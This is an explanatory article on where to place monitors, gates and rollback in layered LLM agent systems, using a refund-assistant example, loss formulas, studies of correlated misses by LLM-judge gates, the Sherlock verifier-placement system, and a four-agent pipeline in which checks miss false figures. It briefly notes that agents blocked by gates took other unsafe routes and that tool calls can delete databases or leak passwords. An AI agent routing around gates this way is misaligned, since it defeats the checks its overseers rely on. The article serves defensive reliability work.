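# Where to place monitoring and rollback in layered AI systems

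## The placement problem and its arithmetic

Monitoring and rollback are the two usual ways to limit harm when a running AI system fails. Monitoring means observing the system in use so that a person or a program learns of a failure. Rollback means returning all or part of the system to an earlier state. Together they require computing time on every request, storage for saved states, and staff to read the alarms, and they make users wait longer. The placement problem is deciding where to put the checks and saved states on a limited budget. The simplest answer is uniform coverage, which gives every part of the system the same checking effort. Targeted coverage gives more to the parts where the developer expects failures to be more frequent or more harmful. It works better than uniform coverage when that expectation is right, but can do much worse when it is wrong.

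### One request and its layers

A layer is a part of a deployment that can fail, and that a developer can check, separately from the rest. For example, an online shop might have a support assistant that can issue refunds. A customer writes that the shop charged her twice. Her message reaches the serving system, which queues requests and runs a large language model on graphics processors. A filter scans the message for abuse and hidden instructions. The model generates a reply and a proposed action, and a second filter scans the reply. An agent, a program that turns model output into a series of steps, then calls the shop's refund tool, which writes a new entry in the payment records.

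Users tend to notice failures in the serving system. In *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services*, Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu (2025) classified 156 severe incidents on a Microsoft model-serving platform between April and June 2025. They attributed about 60% to the inference engine, the software that executes the model. The most common fault there was a timeout, which gives the user an error message.

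A failing model may return a fluent wrong answer with no error code. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) examined an earlier and longer run of Microsoft incidents. Low-quality or invalid content was the main symptom in 10.7% of the severe incidents. In another 3.8%, a content filter malfunctioned and either let harmful text through or blocked harmless text. Some gibberish output came from faulty graphics processors, so a fault in one layer may first become visible in another.

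The agent may refund the whole order instead of the duplicate charge, or repeat the call after a timeout and pay the refund twice. A single tool call can also delete a production database or publish a password, as Yang (2026) points out in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*. Errors in the stored records can cause harm later, because a wrong entry remains after the request that produced it has ended, and another agent may read it the next week and treat it as fact.

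Engineers draw the boundaries between layers in different places. The Amazon Web Services guidance page *AGENTREL01-BP02 Establish modular, fault-isolated layers* splits an agent system into compute, memory, reasoning, orchestration and tool integration. It recommends a health check for each layer, separate timeouts, and a switch that turns off one unreliable tool while the rest keeps working. A health check for every layer is a sensible minimum, but engineers must still decide how much more effort each layer deserves.

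### Monitors, gates and the moment of checking

A monitor is anything that observes a layer and raises an alarm, whether a rule, a classifier, a statistic or a person. A gate is a check that an action must pass before the next step runs. The literature often blurs the two. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a systematic review of 38 studies, found that papers use "runtime monitoring" both for systems that only report a violation and for systems that intervene. The difference matters a lot for the shop, because a monitor tells the staff about a wrong refund, while a gate holds the refund back.

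Rollback needs a restore point, a saved state the system can return to, but some actions have none. Once a refund has reached the customer's bank, the shop can only compensate, which means taking a new action that offsets the old one, such as charging the customer again, with an apology.

Checks also differ in when they run, and Dantas and colleagues sort the field by three moments:

| Moment | What the check can examine | What it cannot do |
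|---|---|---|
| Before execution | The complete plan, for instance whether an identity check precedes the refund | Work without a complete plan, which an agent that improvises step by step does not have |
| During execution | Each action just before it runs, or a few steps ahead | Examine later actions that the agent has not yet generated |
| After execution | The full trace of what happened | Prevent harm within that run |

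Gates on single actions can also fail to make the whole task safe. In one study of agents that carry out transactions with tools, gates blocked 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly because they took other unsafe routes. Dantas and colleagues call this the verifier tax. This is only one study and the exact figures may not hold up, but it is a reason to measure a gate by how the whole task ends as well as by what it blocks.

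Adding gates reduces misses but increases false alarms, because a fault escapes only if every gate misses it, while any one gate can mistakenly stop a harmless action. Three gates that each wrongly stop 5% of harmless actions, independently of one another, together stop $1 - 0.95^3$, or about 14%. Chen and colleagues report that monitors on Microsoft's generative-AI services had a false-alarm rate of 11.0%, compared with 3.8% on its other cloud services, and that engineers lost time on real incidents as a result.

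### Expected loss

A simple formula captures most of the placement problem. For each layer $i$, let $p_i$ be the probability of a failure in some period, $c_i$ the cost of a failure that nobody catches, and $m_i$ the share of failures that the checks miss. The expected loss is

$$L = \sum_i p_i \, c_i \, m_i .$$

Checking effort lowers $m_i$. The next unit of effort is most useful in the layer where it lowers $p_i c_i m_i$ the most, which need not be the layer that fails most often. A rare fault in the payment records may need more checking than a frequent timeout. The formula assumes that a failure does no harm once a check has caught it, so it overstates the benefit of monitors that raise the alarm late.

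It also needs a stopping rule, since checks cost money whether or not anything is wrong. *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (2026) derives one for a step that receives its input from earlier steps. Raising the check from level $v-1$ to level $v$ is worth the extra cost $\kappa_v - \kappa_{v-1}$ as long as

$$\kappa_v - \kappa_{v-1} \le \lambda (1-g)\, \mu\, (\rho_v - \rho_{v-1}).$$

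Here $\lambda$ is the loss from a corrupt result, $\mu$ the probability that the input is already corrupt, $g$ the probability that the step itself introduces an error, and $\rho_v$ the share of inherited errors that a check at level $v$ catches. Suppose the loss from a corrupt result is 100, 10% of inputs are corrupt, and the step introduces an error 5% of the time. Replacing a check that catches 60% of inherited errors with one that catches 90% then reduces the expected loss by at most $100 \times 0.95 \times 0.1 \times 0.3 = 2.85$ per use. Even a perfect check of the input can't catch errors the step itself introduces, so it helps little when most errors come from the step.

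The rule holds only for a fixed $\mu$. In a long chain, each step's output is the next step's input, so checking changes how much corruption reaches later steps. The corrupt share settles at $g/(g + \rho - g\rho)$, where $g$ is the share of steps that introduce an error and $\rho$ is the share of inherited errors that checks catch. If 2% of steps introduce errors, a chain without checks almost certainly ends up corrupt. Checks that catch only a tenth of inherited errors provide most of the benefit, lowering the corrupt share to about 17%. Catching half lowers it to 3.9%, and catching 90% lowers it to 2.2%.

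### A worked example

In a simple example, a system has three layers, A, B and C, whose failures are equally harmful, and the total loss without any checking is 1. The developer estimates that 60% of failures arise in A, 30% in B and 10% in C. The developer has three units of checking to allocate, and each unit halves the share of its layer's failures that go undetected.

Uniform coverage puts one unit on each layer and leaves a loss of $0.30 + 0.15 + 0.05 = 0.50$. To find the best targeted placement, the developer can assign the units one at a time. A first unit on A saves 0.30. After that, a second unit on A or a first unit on B would save 0.15, while a first unit on C would save 0.05. The remaining two units therefore go to A and B, and the loss falls to $0.15 + 0.15 + 0.10 = 0.40$.

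Now suppose the estimate has the order backwards and the true shares are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. The two units on A guard the layer that fails least, and C has no check. The loss is $0.025 + 0.15 + 0.60 = 0.775$.

| Units on A, B, C | Loss if the estimate is right | Loss if it is upside down |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2, 1, 0 | 0.40 | 0.775 |
| 1, 2, 0 | 0.475 | 0.725 |
| 3, 0, 0 | 0.475 | 0.9125 |

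Targeting gains 0.10 when the estimate is right and loses 0.275 when it is wrong. If these are the only two possibilities, and $q$ is the probability that the estimate is right, targeting helps on average when $0.40q + 0.775(1-q) < 0.50$, that is, when $q$ exceeds about 73%. Even two-to-one odds that the estimate is right, or about 67%, are not enough.

The two placements differ only in where one unit goes. It would save half of C's share of failures as a first check on C, but only a quarter of A's share as a second check on A. Moving it to A therefore makes sense only if the developer expects A to produce more than twice as many failures as C.

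An estimate can also be wrong without reversing the whole ranking. If the developer confuses A with B, so that the true shares are 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1, the targeted placement leaves 0.475 and still beats uniform coverage. Confusing B with C leaves exactly 0.50, the same as uniform coverage. The serious mistake is to leave a layer uncovered when it is the main source of failures. A developer who cannot put any probability on the estimate may prefer worst-case placement, which minimizes the largest possible loss. In this example, that means placing one unit on each layer.

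### Where the estimates come from

Failure shares usually come from incident records, and the two Microsoft studies report quite different shares. Ranganathan and colleagues attributed about 60% of incidents to the inference engine, 20% to infrastructure, 16% to model configuration and 4% to operations. Chen and colleagues attributed 27.2% to infrastructure, 24.5% to configuration, 21.5% to code bugs, 14.1% to customers' misuse of the service and 12.7% to operators' errors. Part of the gap arises because the studies use different labels and cover different periods, with the second ending in February 2024. Still, a team that used one study's shares to place its checks would place them badly for the incidents in the other.

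The benefit of targeting also depends on how unevenly failures are spread across categories. Suppose again that all failures cost the same, that each unit halves the misses, and that there are as many units as categories. The best targeted placement lowers the loss from 0.50 to 0.37 with the lopsided shares in Ranganathan and colleagues' record, but only to 0.496 with the flatter shares in Chen and colleagues' record. The smaller gain hardly justifies the risk of being wrong.

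Incident counts also don't measure severity, so a timeout counts as much as a harmful answer, and they include only the failures that somebody noticed. In Chen and colleagues' data, people rather than monitors reported 38.3% of the generative-AI incidents, against 13.7% for other services. A poorly monitored layer will tend to have few recorded incidents and look safer than it is, and a developer who uses those counts to decide where to add monitoring will leave it poorly monitored.

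### Layered defence and common-cause failure

Developers usually stack several checks against each fault. The usual picture of this stack is the Swiss cheese model of the psychologist James Reason. *Human error* (Reason, 2000) describes each defence as a slice of cheese with holes that are "continually opening, shutting, and shifting their location". A hole in one slice normally does no harm, but an accident happens when the holes in many slices briefly line up and let a hazard through.

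Reason gives two causes for the holes. Active failures are slips and violations by people in direct contact with the system, and their effects are usually brief. Latent conditions are weaknesses built in by earlier design or management decisions, such as understaffing or alarms that nobody trusts, and they can lie dormant for years. Latent conditions are the bigger problem for anyone who counts slices, because one decision can open holes in several of them. An active failure can also do this, as when the operators at Chernobyl switched off one safety system after another.

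How much protection stacked checks add depends on whether their failures are independent. If three checks each miss 10% of faults and their misses are unrelated, a fault escapes all three with probability $0.1^3$, or 0.1%. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) gives the extremes for ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time. All ten fail together once in ten billion cases if their failures are independent, and once in ten if they are perfectly correlated.

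Real stacks lie somewhere between these extremes, and even a small common cause can raise the joint miss rate sharply. Suppose that one fault in twenty defeats all three checks at once, perhaps because it corrupts the log they all read, and that each check independently misses 10% of the remaining faults. The joint miss rate is then $0.05 + 0.95 \times 0.001$, or about 5.1%, roughly fifty times the 0.1% rate for fully independent checks. A fourth check that reads the same log would lower it only to 5.01%.

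Checks can fail together even without a shared defect, because some cases are hard for everyone. If half of all cases are easy and two checks never miss them, while each check misses 20% of the hard half, both have an average miss rate of 10%. Together they miss 2%, not 1%. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, writes the general form for a builder who introduces a flaw with probability $b(x)$ on task $x$ and a verifier who misses it with probability $t(x)$:

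$$P_{\text{escape}} = \mathbb{E}[b]\,\mathbb{E}[t] + \mathrm{Cov}(b,t).$$

The covariance is positive when the same tasks are difficult for both. Ghanem argues that shared training data, a shared base model or shared tools increase it, so two formally independent companies that license the same model may have the same blind spots. This is still a hypothesis for AI systems that build, defend and test the same software, but there are measurements for narrower settings.

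Yang tested stacked gates on 1,119 labelled agent actions, including 560 dangerous ones that the gates should have blocked. One gate was a set of 174 text patterns, and the others were language models acting as judges. The patterns missed 13.4% of the dangerous actions and one judge missed 10.5%. If their misses were independent, both would have missed the same action 1.4% of the time, close to the 1.3% observed. Two judges that each missed 10.5% should have missed 1.1% together, but they missed 5.2%. On the strictest count of misses, any two judges were worth between 1.2 and 1.4 independent layers, while the patterns plus a judge were worth about two. Yang could not determine from the data how much the judges' misses overlapped because some actions were hard to judge, and how much because the judges were similar.

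A check's accuracy on its own was a poor guide to how much it added to a stack. Extra cloud-security patterns lowered the rule gate's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1% but caught nothing that a stack of three judges had let through. A crude blocklist that missed 85.7% of dangerous actions on its own still caught a few that such a stack had let through. These results have a serious limit, because they come from a fixed set of cases with no attacker adapting to the gates. *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* describes holes that open and close at random, whereas an attacker looks for a place where they already line up.

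In the worked example, the second unit on layer A halves the misses again only if it fails independently of the first. If both units are language-model judges, together equivalent to 1.3 independent units, they miss $0.5^{1.3}$, or about 41%, of A's failures instead of 25%. The targeted placement then leaves a loss of 0.49 even with a perfect estimate, which removes nearly all its advantage over uniform coverage. Concentrating checks on one layer therefore requires different kinds of check as well as a good estimate.

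Checks can still help when their failures are correlated. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated a 1986 experiment in which 27 programmers each wrote a version of the same missile-defence program, but used AI coding agents instead of people. The agents produced 48 versions that passed the entry test. In tests on a million random inputs, two or more versions failed together on 429, when about 115 would be expected if the versions failed independently. Many of the shared failures came from difficult or ambiguous passages in the specification. A majority vote among three versions still lowered the average number of failures from 387 to 131, and 11,844 of the 17,296 possible trios never failed.

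### Detection delay

Detection delay is the time, or the number of steps, between a failure and the alarm, and it determines how much of the damage can still be undone. A shop can cancel a mistaken refund while it is pending. A day later the money has left the shop's account, the monthly accounts include the refund, and other programs have acted on the entry. Rolling back the whole database would also erase every legitimate order since the last restore point, so the spacing of restore points matters a lot for agents that change records.

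Delays of this length are common. On the platform that Ranganathan and colleagues studied, a quarter of severe incidents took more than about 32 hours from onset to mitigation in April 2025 and more than about 49 hours in May. Engineers used rollback to withdraw a faulty release or configuration in 15.2% of the severe incidents that Chen and colleagues analysed. Such a rollback repairs the service from then on, but it does not recall the answers that customers have already received or undo the actions that agents took based on them.

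The loss formula can include this. Let $r_i$ be the share of a failure's cost that remains after the alarm has sounded and the staff have undone what they can:

$$L = \sum_i p_i \, c_i \,\bigl[m_i + (1-m_i)\, r_i\bigr].$$

A monitor that catches 90% of failures, but only after half the damage has become permanent, leaves $0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.5 = 0.55$ of the original loss. A gate that catches only 60% of failures, but before the action runs, leaves 0.40. For an action that can't be rolled back, such as making a bank transfer or publishing a password, a less accurate check before the action can therefore prevent more loss than a more accurate one after it.

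## Sherlock: checking the steps whose errors do most damage

A new workflow has no incident record to guide the placement of checks, but its developer can deliberately introduce a fault into one step at a time and measure how much each fault damages the result. Ro, Qiu and colleagues (2025), at Microsoft and the University of Texas at Austin, used this idea to build *Sherlock*. It puts gates, which the paper calls verifiers, on the steps where a fault does the most damage. Later steps can start before a gate has finished. If the gate then rejects the output, Sherlock discards the work that depended on it and runs those steps again.

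Sherlock represents a workflow as a graph whose nodes are steps and whose edges carry the output of one step to another. A step is usually one call to a language model, sometimes with a tool such as web search. A developer can write the graph by hand, or a language model acting as a planner can generate a new one for every task. Nobody has tested a newly generated graph before it runs, so the rule for placing checks uses only features that every graph has, such as a step's position and its number of inputs.

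### Scoring steps by injected faults

The experiment starts with a normal run, which gives a final answer $y$. Ro and colleagues then inject a fault at one step $n$, rerun everything downstream and get another answer, $y'$. The difference $\Delta(y, y')$ is the change in accuracy. Averaged over many faults, it gives the step's damage score:

$$\text{damage}(n) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{faults}}\bigl[\Delta(y, y')\bigr].$$

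Language models normally pick words partly at random, which would make the comparison less clear, so the experimenters turned off this randomness by setting the model's temperature to zero.

They injected three kinds of fault and weighted them by how often each occurs in practice:

| Injected fault | Failure it imitates | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the step's instruction | The agent misreads its task or role | 28.63% |
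| Remove some or all of the earlier conversation | Information gets lost between agents | 18.68% |
| Replace the step's output with a faulty one | Bad reasoning, derailed tasks, syntax errors | 52.69% |

The shares come from an earlier analysis of multi-agent failures. Ro and colleagues mapped its categories onto their own three, left out control-flow failures (such as agents that repeat steps or don't stop) and verification failures, and rescaled the rest.

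These weights can change the ranking. Suppose that at step X a faulty output removes 0.9 of the accuracy, a replaced instruction 0.3 and lost context 0.2, while the figures for step Y are 0.5, 0.7 and 0.6. With the shares above, X scores 0.60 and Y scores 0.58, so X gets a gate first. If the three faults were equally common, X would score 0.47 and Y would score 0.60, so Y would get a gate first.

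Ro and colleagues ran the experiment on more than 100 graphs and collected over 15,000 traces from instruction-following, mathematics and coding tasks. Faults in the last step did the most damage because no later step could correct them. Faults in the first step were the next most damaging, since a misreading there tended to spread through the whole workflow. Faults in the steps between did the least damage because later steps often corrected them. Failures were also more damaging in steps that combine many inputs, but the number of steps that a step feeds made little difference.

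The result for last steps is partly due to the method. Replacing the output of the last step means replacing the final answer, and more than half of the injected faults were of this kind. The result for middle steps is more informative, and failures that nobody injected give it some support. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) compared where it placed the origin of failures with the decisive steps that human annotators had marked in 88 runs. When the study placed the origin later than the annotators did, the marked step was usually a real error that the agents later repaired, and the failure came from a different fault that they never corrected.

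### Two or three gates on a small graph

Sherlock puts the first gate on the last step and the second gate on the first step. It then adds gates to the steps in between, starting with those that have the most inputs, until the budget runs out.

The online shop's refund assistant could work in five steps. Step 1 reads the complaint and passes it to steps 2 and 3, which fetch the order and the card payments. Step 4 compares the order with the payments and decides whether the shop charged the customer twice. Step 5 writes the reply and proposes a refund. With a budget of two gates, the rule places them at steps 5 and 1. A third gate goes to step 4, the only step with two inputs, which leaves steps 2 and 3 unchecked.

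A later experiment with coding agents also supports checking near the end. In *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026), agents resolved 76.6% of tasks when only the closing phase was checked, which covered 4% of steps and cost 1.29 times as much as the baseline. They resolved 76.2% with checks in the phase where the agent writes its fix, which covered 9% of steps, and 75.0% with checks on every fifth step, which covered 21%. I would not read much into these small differences in accuracy alone. The stronger evidence is that closing-phase checks did no worse than checks on every fifth step, with about a fifth as many steps checked.

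### How often each step fails

The damage score estimates only one part of the expected loss, the loss $c_i$ from an uncaught failure. It leaves out $p_i$, the probability that the step fails, so ranking steps by damage alone treats them all as equally likely to fail.

*Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (2025) measured how often the planner, the first agent in a pipeline, introduced an error. Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in 0.79% of cases on a set of coding questions, and GPT-4o in 40.49% of cases on a set of exam questions. The study also traced the vast majority of unrecoverable failures to a flawed initial plan.

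Results from other studies of natural failures are more mixed. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) found that failures in two hand-built agent systems clustered in the early steps, where a central agent plans and assigns the work. But across the systems it examined, agents that browse the web or edit code were the most prone to error. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, faults entered most often while agents were executing a task (34 runs) or deliberating about it (24), and less often when they received it (13). These patterns depend on the model, the task and how the agents work together, so a developer can't simply copy one of them.

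Invented failure rates for the refund assistant show how much this can matter:

| Step | Damage if it fails | Probability of failure | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Read the complaint | 0.5 | 10% | 0.050 |
| 2. Fetch the order | 0.2 | 2% | 0.004 |
| 3. Fetch the payments | 0.2 | 15% | 0.030 |
| 4. Compare them | 0.4 | 5% | 0.020 |
| 5. Write the reply | 0.8 | 2% | 0.016 |

If a gate catches every error that arises in its own step and none that the step inherits, Sherlock's two gates, on steps 5 and 1, remove 0.066 of the total loss of 0.120. Gates on steps 1 and 3 would remove 0.080, and two gates placed at random would remove 0.048 on average. Choosing gates by damage score is therefore better than random placement here, but it leaves out step 3, a payment lookup that fails often and does modest harm each time. If step 1 failed only 0.79% of the time, its expected loss would fall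 to 0.004, and a gate there would prevent very little loss.

Failure rates are harder to measure than damage, because someone has to work out which step caused each failure. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*'s tests on Magentic-One, one of the hand-built systems, automatic attribution identified the right step for 52% of late errors but only 8% of early ones. Early mistakes often go unnoticed until something else breaks, and they also become harder to detect as later agents rewrite them, according to *The Hallucination Snowball* (2026). A developer who relied on automatic attribution to count failures could easily put too few gates at the start.

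### Choosing the check

Once Sherlock has chosen a step, it has to choose a verifier. The options differ in who does the checking:

- In self-refinement, the same model criticizes and revises its answer. A variant gives the criticism to a larger model.
- In self-consistency, the model answers several times and the majority answer wins.
- A judge model can compare answers from two models, or the models can first debate and revise them.

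One such check on a single output took up to 28.9 times as long as running the step unchecked and cost up to 53.2 times as much. More expensive checks were not always better, and some checks made the answers worse. Ro and colleagues compared two forms of self-consistency, both using a model trained as a judge. In one, the judge selected the existing answer closest to the majority, and in the other, it wrote a new answer from all of them.

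| Test set | No check | Select an answer | Write a new answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading) | 59.0% | 62.0% | 58.0% |
| HotpotQA (questions) | 74.5% | 75.5% | 70.5% |
| GTA (tool use) | 65.8% | 71.4% | 39.7% |
| HumanEval (code) | 60.8% | 76.2% | 65.2% |
| MBPP (code) | 44.5% | 58.1% | 49.9% |

Training a model to grade answers can weaken its ability to follow other instructions, which probably explains the collapse on tool use. This judge often failed to follow the format that a tool call requires. A gate can therefore introduce its own errors, which the loss formula leaves out.

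Sherlock scores each verifier $v$ on a prompt $\tau$ by its accuracy gain $P$ minus its cost $C$:

$$U(v,\tau) = P(v,\tau) - \lambda\, C(v,\tau).$$

The user sets $\lambda$, the number of accuracy points subtracted from a verifier's score for each unit of cost. Suppose one verifier adds 10 points of accuracy at a cost of 5, and another adds 12 points at a cost of 20. With $\lambda = 0.5$, they score 7.5 and 2, so the first is the better choice. Lowering $\lambda$ to 0.1 changes the scores to 9.5 and 10, which favors the second.

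The correct answer is unknown while the workflow is running, so Sherlock has to predict these scores from the prompt. Ro and colleagues trained a small model, the selector, on prompts for which they had measured the accuracy and cost of every verifier. Training makes the selector more likely to choose verifiers that score above the average for a prompt and less likely to choose the others. If a verifier tends to miss the same errors as the model it checks, its measured gain is small and the selector learns to avoid it.

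Small verifiers may be enough for some work. In *SWE-VERIFIER*, a model with 4 billion parameters resolved 76.0% of coding tasks at 1.28 times the baseline cost. This matched the accuracy of a frontier model checking itself, without most of the checking cost.

### Running ahead of the check

When a workflow waits for a slow check, every later step is delayed, often without any change to the output. On instruction, coding and mathematics tasks, most verifiers left the answer unchanged in more than 60 to 80% of cases. Sherlock therefore uses speculative execution, starting the next steps on the unverified output while the check runs in the background. If the check confirms the output, the workflow has lost no time. If the check changes it, Sherlock may have to discard the later steps and rerun them.

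The time that the check takes limits how far the workflow can run ahead. If a check takes 10 seconds and each later step takes 4, two steps fit into the wait. The expected waste is

$$C_{\text{spec}} = (1-m)\sum_{j}\bigl(C^{\,j}_{\text{exec}} + C^{\,j}_{\text{vrf}}\bigr),$$

where $m$ is the probability that the check leaves the output unchanged, and the sum adds the costs of running and checking each speculative step $j$. If each of the two steps costs 1 cent to run and 3 cents to check, 8 cents are at stake. With $m = 0.7$, the expected waste is 2.4 cents. For tool use, $m$ fell to between 0.10 and 0.13 with some verifiers, and at 0.10 the waste would be 7.2 cents. Users can set a limit on this cost.

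A revised output does not always require a rollback, since the verifier may only have changed the wording. Asking another language model whether two answers mean the same takes 2 to 3 seconds. Sherlock instead computes ROUGE-L in less than 0.05 seconds. This score is based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. If the score is above a threshold, Sherlock keeps the work done in later steps.

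Ro and colleagues tested how well this score separates equivalent answers from different ones. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the score reached 0.83 for instruction tasks and 0.88 for tool use. It was close to chance or worse for code and mathematics, so Sherlock always rolls back on those tasks.

The score works least well for small changes with large consequences. Take the sentence "The shop will refund 40 dollars to your card within five working days." If the verifier changes 40 to 400, twelve of the thirteen words still match and the score is 0.92. With a threshold loose enough to tolerate rewording, the later steps would probably keep the wrong amount. For refunds, it would be better to compare the amount and the account number exactly.

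After a rollback, Sherlock treats the rerun step as complete and does not check it again. A verifier that replaces a correct answer with a wrong one can therefore trigger a rollback and pass the wrong answer to later steps.

### When later steps act on the world

With speculation, the next step may already have run when a check raises an alarm, so the check acts as a monitor rather than a gate for any action that takes effect outside the workflow. If step 5 of the refund assistant issued the refund while the check on step 4 was still pending, a rollback would correct the reply but not recover the money.

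Ro and colleagues describe no rule that stops such actions from running early. Other work on speculation treats such a rule as essential. *Speculative Actions* (2025), which the Sherlock paper cites, limits speculation to cases where the system can reverse or repair a mistake. *Cost-Aware Speculative Execution for LLM-Agent Workflows* (2026) allows it for steps that only read or generate text, and for writes that a corrected rerun will overwrite. It forbids running a step early if that step sends an email or charges a card, however much time this is expected to save.

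*SPECMEM* (2026) tested the rule in a simulation with streams of 400 tool calls, 45% of which went to tools with irreversible effects, such as moving money or deleting data. Running every drafted call before its check had finished produced 124 wrong irreversible actions. Holding back calls in which the system had low confidence reduced the harm but did not eliminate it. Holding back every tool that its developer had declared unsafe produced no wrong irreversible actions and still let 214 calls run early. That result follows from the rule itself, so it holds only if developers have declared every unsafe tool. Labelling each tool takes little work, though, and Sherlock's scheduler could use the labels.

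The damage score has the same gap, since it measures only the accuracy of the final answer. If a middle step paid the refund twice and step 5 still wrote a correct reply, the score would record no damage. For agents that change records or spend money, a developer would have to include the harm from those actions in $\Delta$ before using it to place gates.

### What the evaluation supports

Ro and colleagues tested Sherlock with Llama 3.1 8B, a fairly small model, carrying out the steps. Accuracy was 18.3% higher on average than without verification. Verification cost 26.0% less than with AFlow, which uses a Monte Carlo search to try out different workflows and add checking steps to them. The paper's headline saving in time, up to 48.7%, comes from the coding benchmark, and the other two gained less:

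| Benchmark | Less time to the unverified result | Less time to the verified result |
|---|---|---|
| CoTCollection (instructions) | 51.4% | 21.9% |
| OMEGA (mathematics) | 53.4% | 30.6% |
| LiveCodeBench (code) | 62.9% | 48.7% |

These are reductions in the mean, compared with Sherlock without speculation. They are less dependable for the slowest requests. At the 99th percentile on OMEGA, the time to a verified result fell by only 5.5%.

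It is also unclear how far the placement rule would apply to other work. Ro and colleagues derived it from CoTCollection, OMEGA and HumanEval, then tested it on the first two and on a different set of coding tasks. For a new domain, Sherlock needs example runs with the output of every step and the correct final answer. The shop could get these by having staff settle a few hundred old complaints. A team whose agents write market analyses would struggle to produce them, because a market analysis has no single correct answer to compare with.

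A developer who has suitable examples can at least replace the borrowed mix of faults. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) presents a tool that injects faults where agents, models and tools exchange data, and records in the trace whether the effects stay local or spread. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) lists several other tools, including AgentChaos, which alters a model's responses. Developers can use such tools to measure damage in their own workflows, but they must still get the failure rates from logs of real use.

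The 18.3% accuracy gain combines the effects of placement and verifier choice, so it does not show how much placement contributed. To measure that, Ro and colleagues compared their placement rule with random and evenly spaced gates, using the same budget and the same method of choosing verifiers. Their rule consistently gave higher accuracy for less money, though the paper shows the size of the advantage only in a chart.

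Random placement is a weak baseline, however, because it often leaves the last step unchecked. Two gates placed at random in the five-step refund workflow would miss the last step 60% of the time. Sherlock always checks that step, which may account for much of its advantage. A harder test would compare Sherlock with spending the whole budget on the last step, or with spreading it over every step using cheaper checks. Ro and colleagues argue that checking only the last step misses the chance to stop errors early and that checking every step costs too much, but they did not compare either approach with Sherlock at equal cost.

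## Checks between agents compared with one check at the end

Sherlock ranks steps by how much damage a fault there does, but a gate at a high-ranked step helps only if it can detect the fault. In *The Hallucination Snowball*, a paper from a 2026 workshop at the International Conference on Machine Learning, Prabhjot Singh and Bhushan Pawar measured how much harder faults become to detect as later agents rework the text. They also compared gates at every hand-off between agents with a single check at the end.

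### One false figure through four agents

The test system writes short financial reports. A Researcher agent extracts exact figures from a company's filings. An Analyst computes yearly changes and ratios from those figures, a Writer turns the results into 300 to 500 words of prose, and a Reviewer checks the prose for internal consistency. Each later agent sees only the text from the agent before it, so only the Researcher sees the filings.

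In the paper's example, the Researcher gives Boeing's cost of goods sold as 71.2 billion dollars instead of 63.1 billion. The Analyst uses this figure to compute an 8.3% rise over the previous year. The Writer reports "significant cost headwinds" and blames them on supply-chain disruptions. The Reviewer has nothing to compare the figure with and approves the text as well-structured analysis. An 8.3% rise to 71.2 billion implies costs of about 65.7 billion the year before. If that earlier figure is right, Boeing's costs fell by about 4%.

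The experiment used 140 questions from FinanceBench, a set of questions about real company filings with known answers. After the Researcher had finished, a script altered two or three numbers per question, 346 in all. It shifted dollar amounts and other large numbers by 15 to 40%, and percentages by 3 to 12 points. Singh and Pawar then checked each agent's output for the false figures in two ways. GPT-4o acted as an auditor without source documents and flagged whatever looked suspicious. A simple program compared the numbers in the text with the correct ones.

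| Output of | GPT-4o, no sources | Program with the right figures | Either method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 72.0% | 91.9% | 97.7% |
| Analyst | 60.4% | 73.1% | 84.4% |
| Writer | 53.2% | 65.0% | 76.3% |
| Reviewer | 50.9% | 67.1% | 76.3% |

More than half of GPT-4o's decline came at the first hand-off, which converted raw figures into changes and ratios that an auditor has to work backwards from. The Reviewer's step made little difference. At least one method found 70.5% of the false figures at every stage. In the final reports, neither method found 82 of the 346 false figures.

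A stronger auditor helps up to a point. When other models examined the Researcher's output, detection ranged from 51.4% for Llama 3 70B to 87.0% for Qwen3.5. All of them found false percentages more easily than false dollar amounts. An extra ten percentage points often looks absurd, but costs of $71 billion are about as plausible for Boeing as costs of $63 billion, so an auditor needs the filing to tell which is correct.

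### Three versions of the pipeline

The comparison of placements used three versions of the system, all with four agents running on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The first had no checks. The second had a program at the end that compared the Reviewer's output with reference values. The third ran the same kind of program at each of the three hand-offs and attached corrections for the next agent.

| | No check | End check | Gate at every hand-off |
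|---|---|---|---|
| False figures that reached the final report | 60.7% | 58.4% | 16.2% |
| Reports with no injected false figure | 18.6% | 20.0% | 68.6% |
| Rated quality (1 to 5) | 4.16 | 4.44 | 3.93 |

The gates added about 0.9 seconds in total, while each agent took 3 to 5 seconds. The larger drawback was the drop in rated quality from 4.44 to 3.93. In 87 of the 266 cases the gates caught, the false value disappeared but the next agent did not replace it with the right one, leaving a gap in the report. The quality rating measured internal consistency but did not measure whether the numbers were true, so a fluent report based on a false figure could score higher than an accurate one with a gap.

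### What differed besides placement

The end check and the gates differed in more than placement, though Singh and Pawar argue otherwise. The end check could report a false figure but could not correct it or hold the report back, so it could not lower the share of false figures that reached the final report. The 2.3-point difference between no check and an end check is therefore probably just variation between runs.

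The check also cannot have caused the rise in rated quality from 4.16 to 4.44, because it changed nothing in the reports. The gates lowered quality by 0.51 points compared with the reports rated 4.44, but by only 0.23 points compared with the unchecked reports. The 0.23-point drop is smaller than the 0.28-point gap between the two versions whose reports no check had changed.

An end check that could send a report back for correction would have been a fairer comparison. In the first experiment, the program still found 67.1% of the false figures in the Reviewer's output. Those agents ran on a different model, so the rate may not apply here, but it suggests that such a check could have removed many of the false figures.

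The design also favored the first gate because every false figure entered just before it, so that gate could in principle catch them all. In real use, an Analyst can also miscalculate and a Writer can misquote, and the first gate will miss these errors because it has already run.

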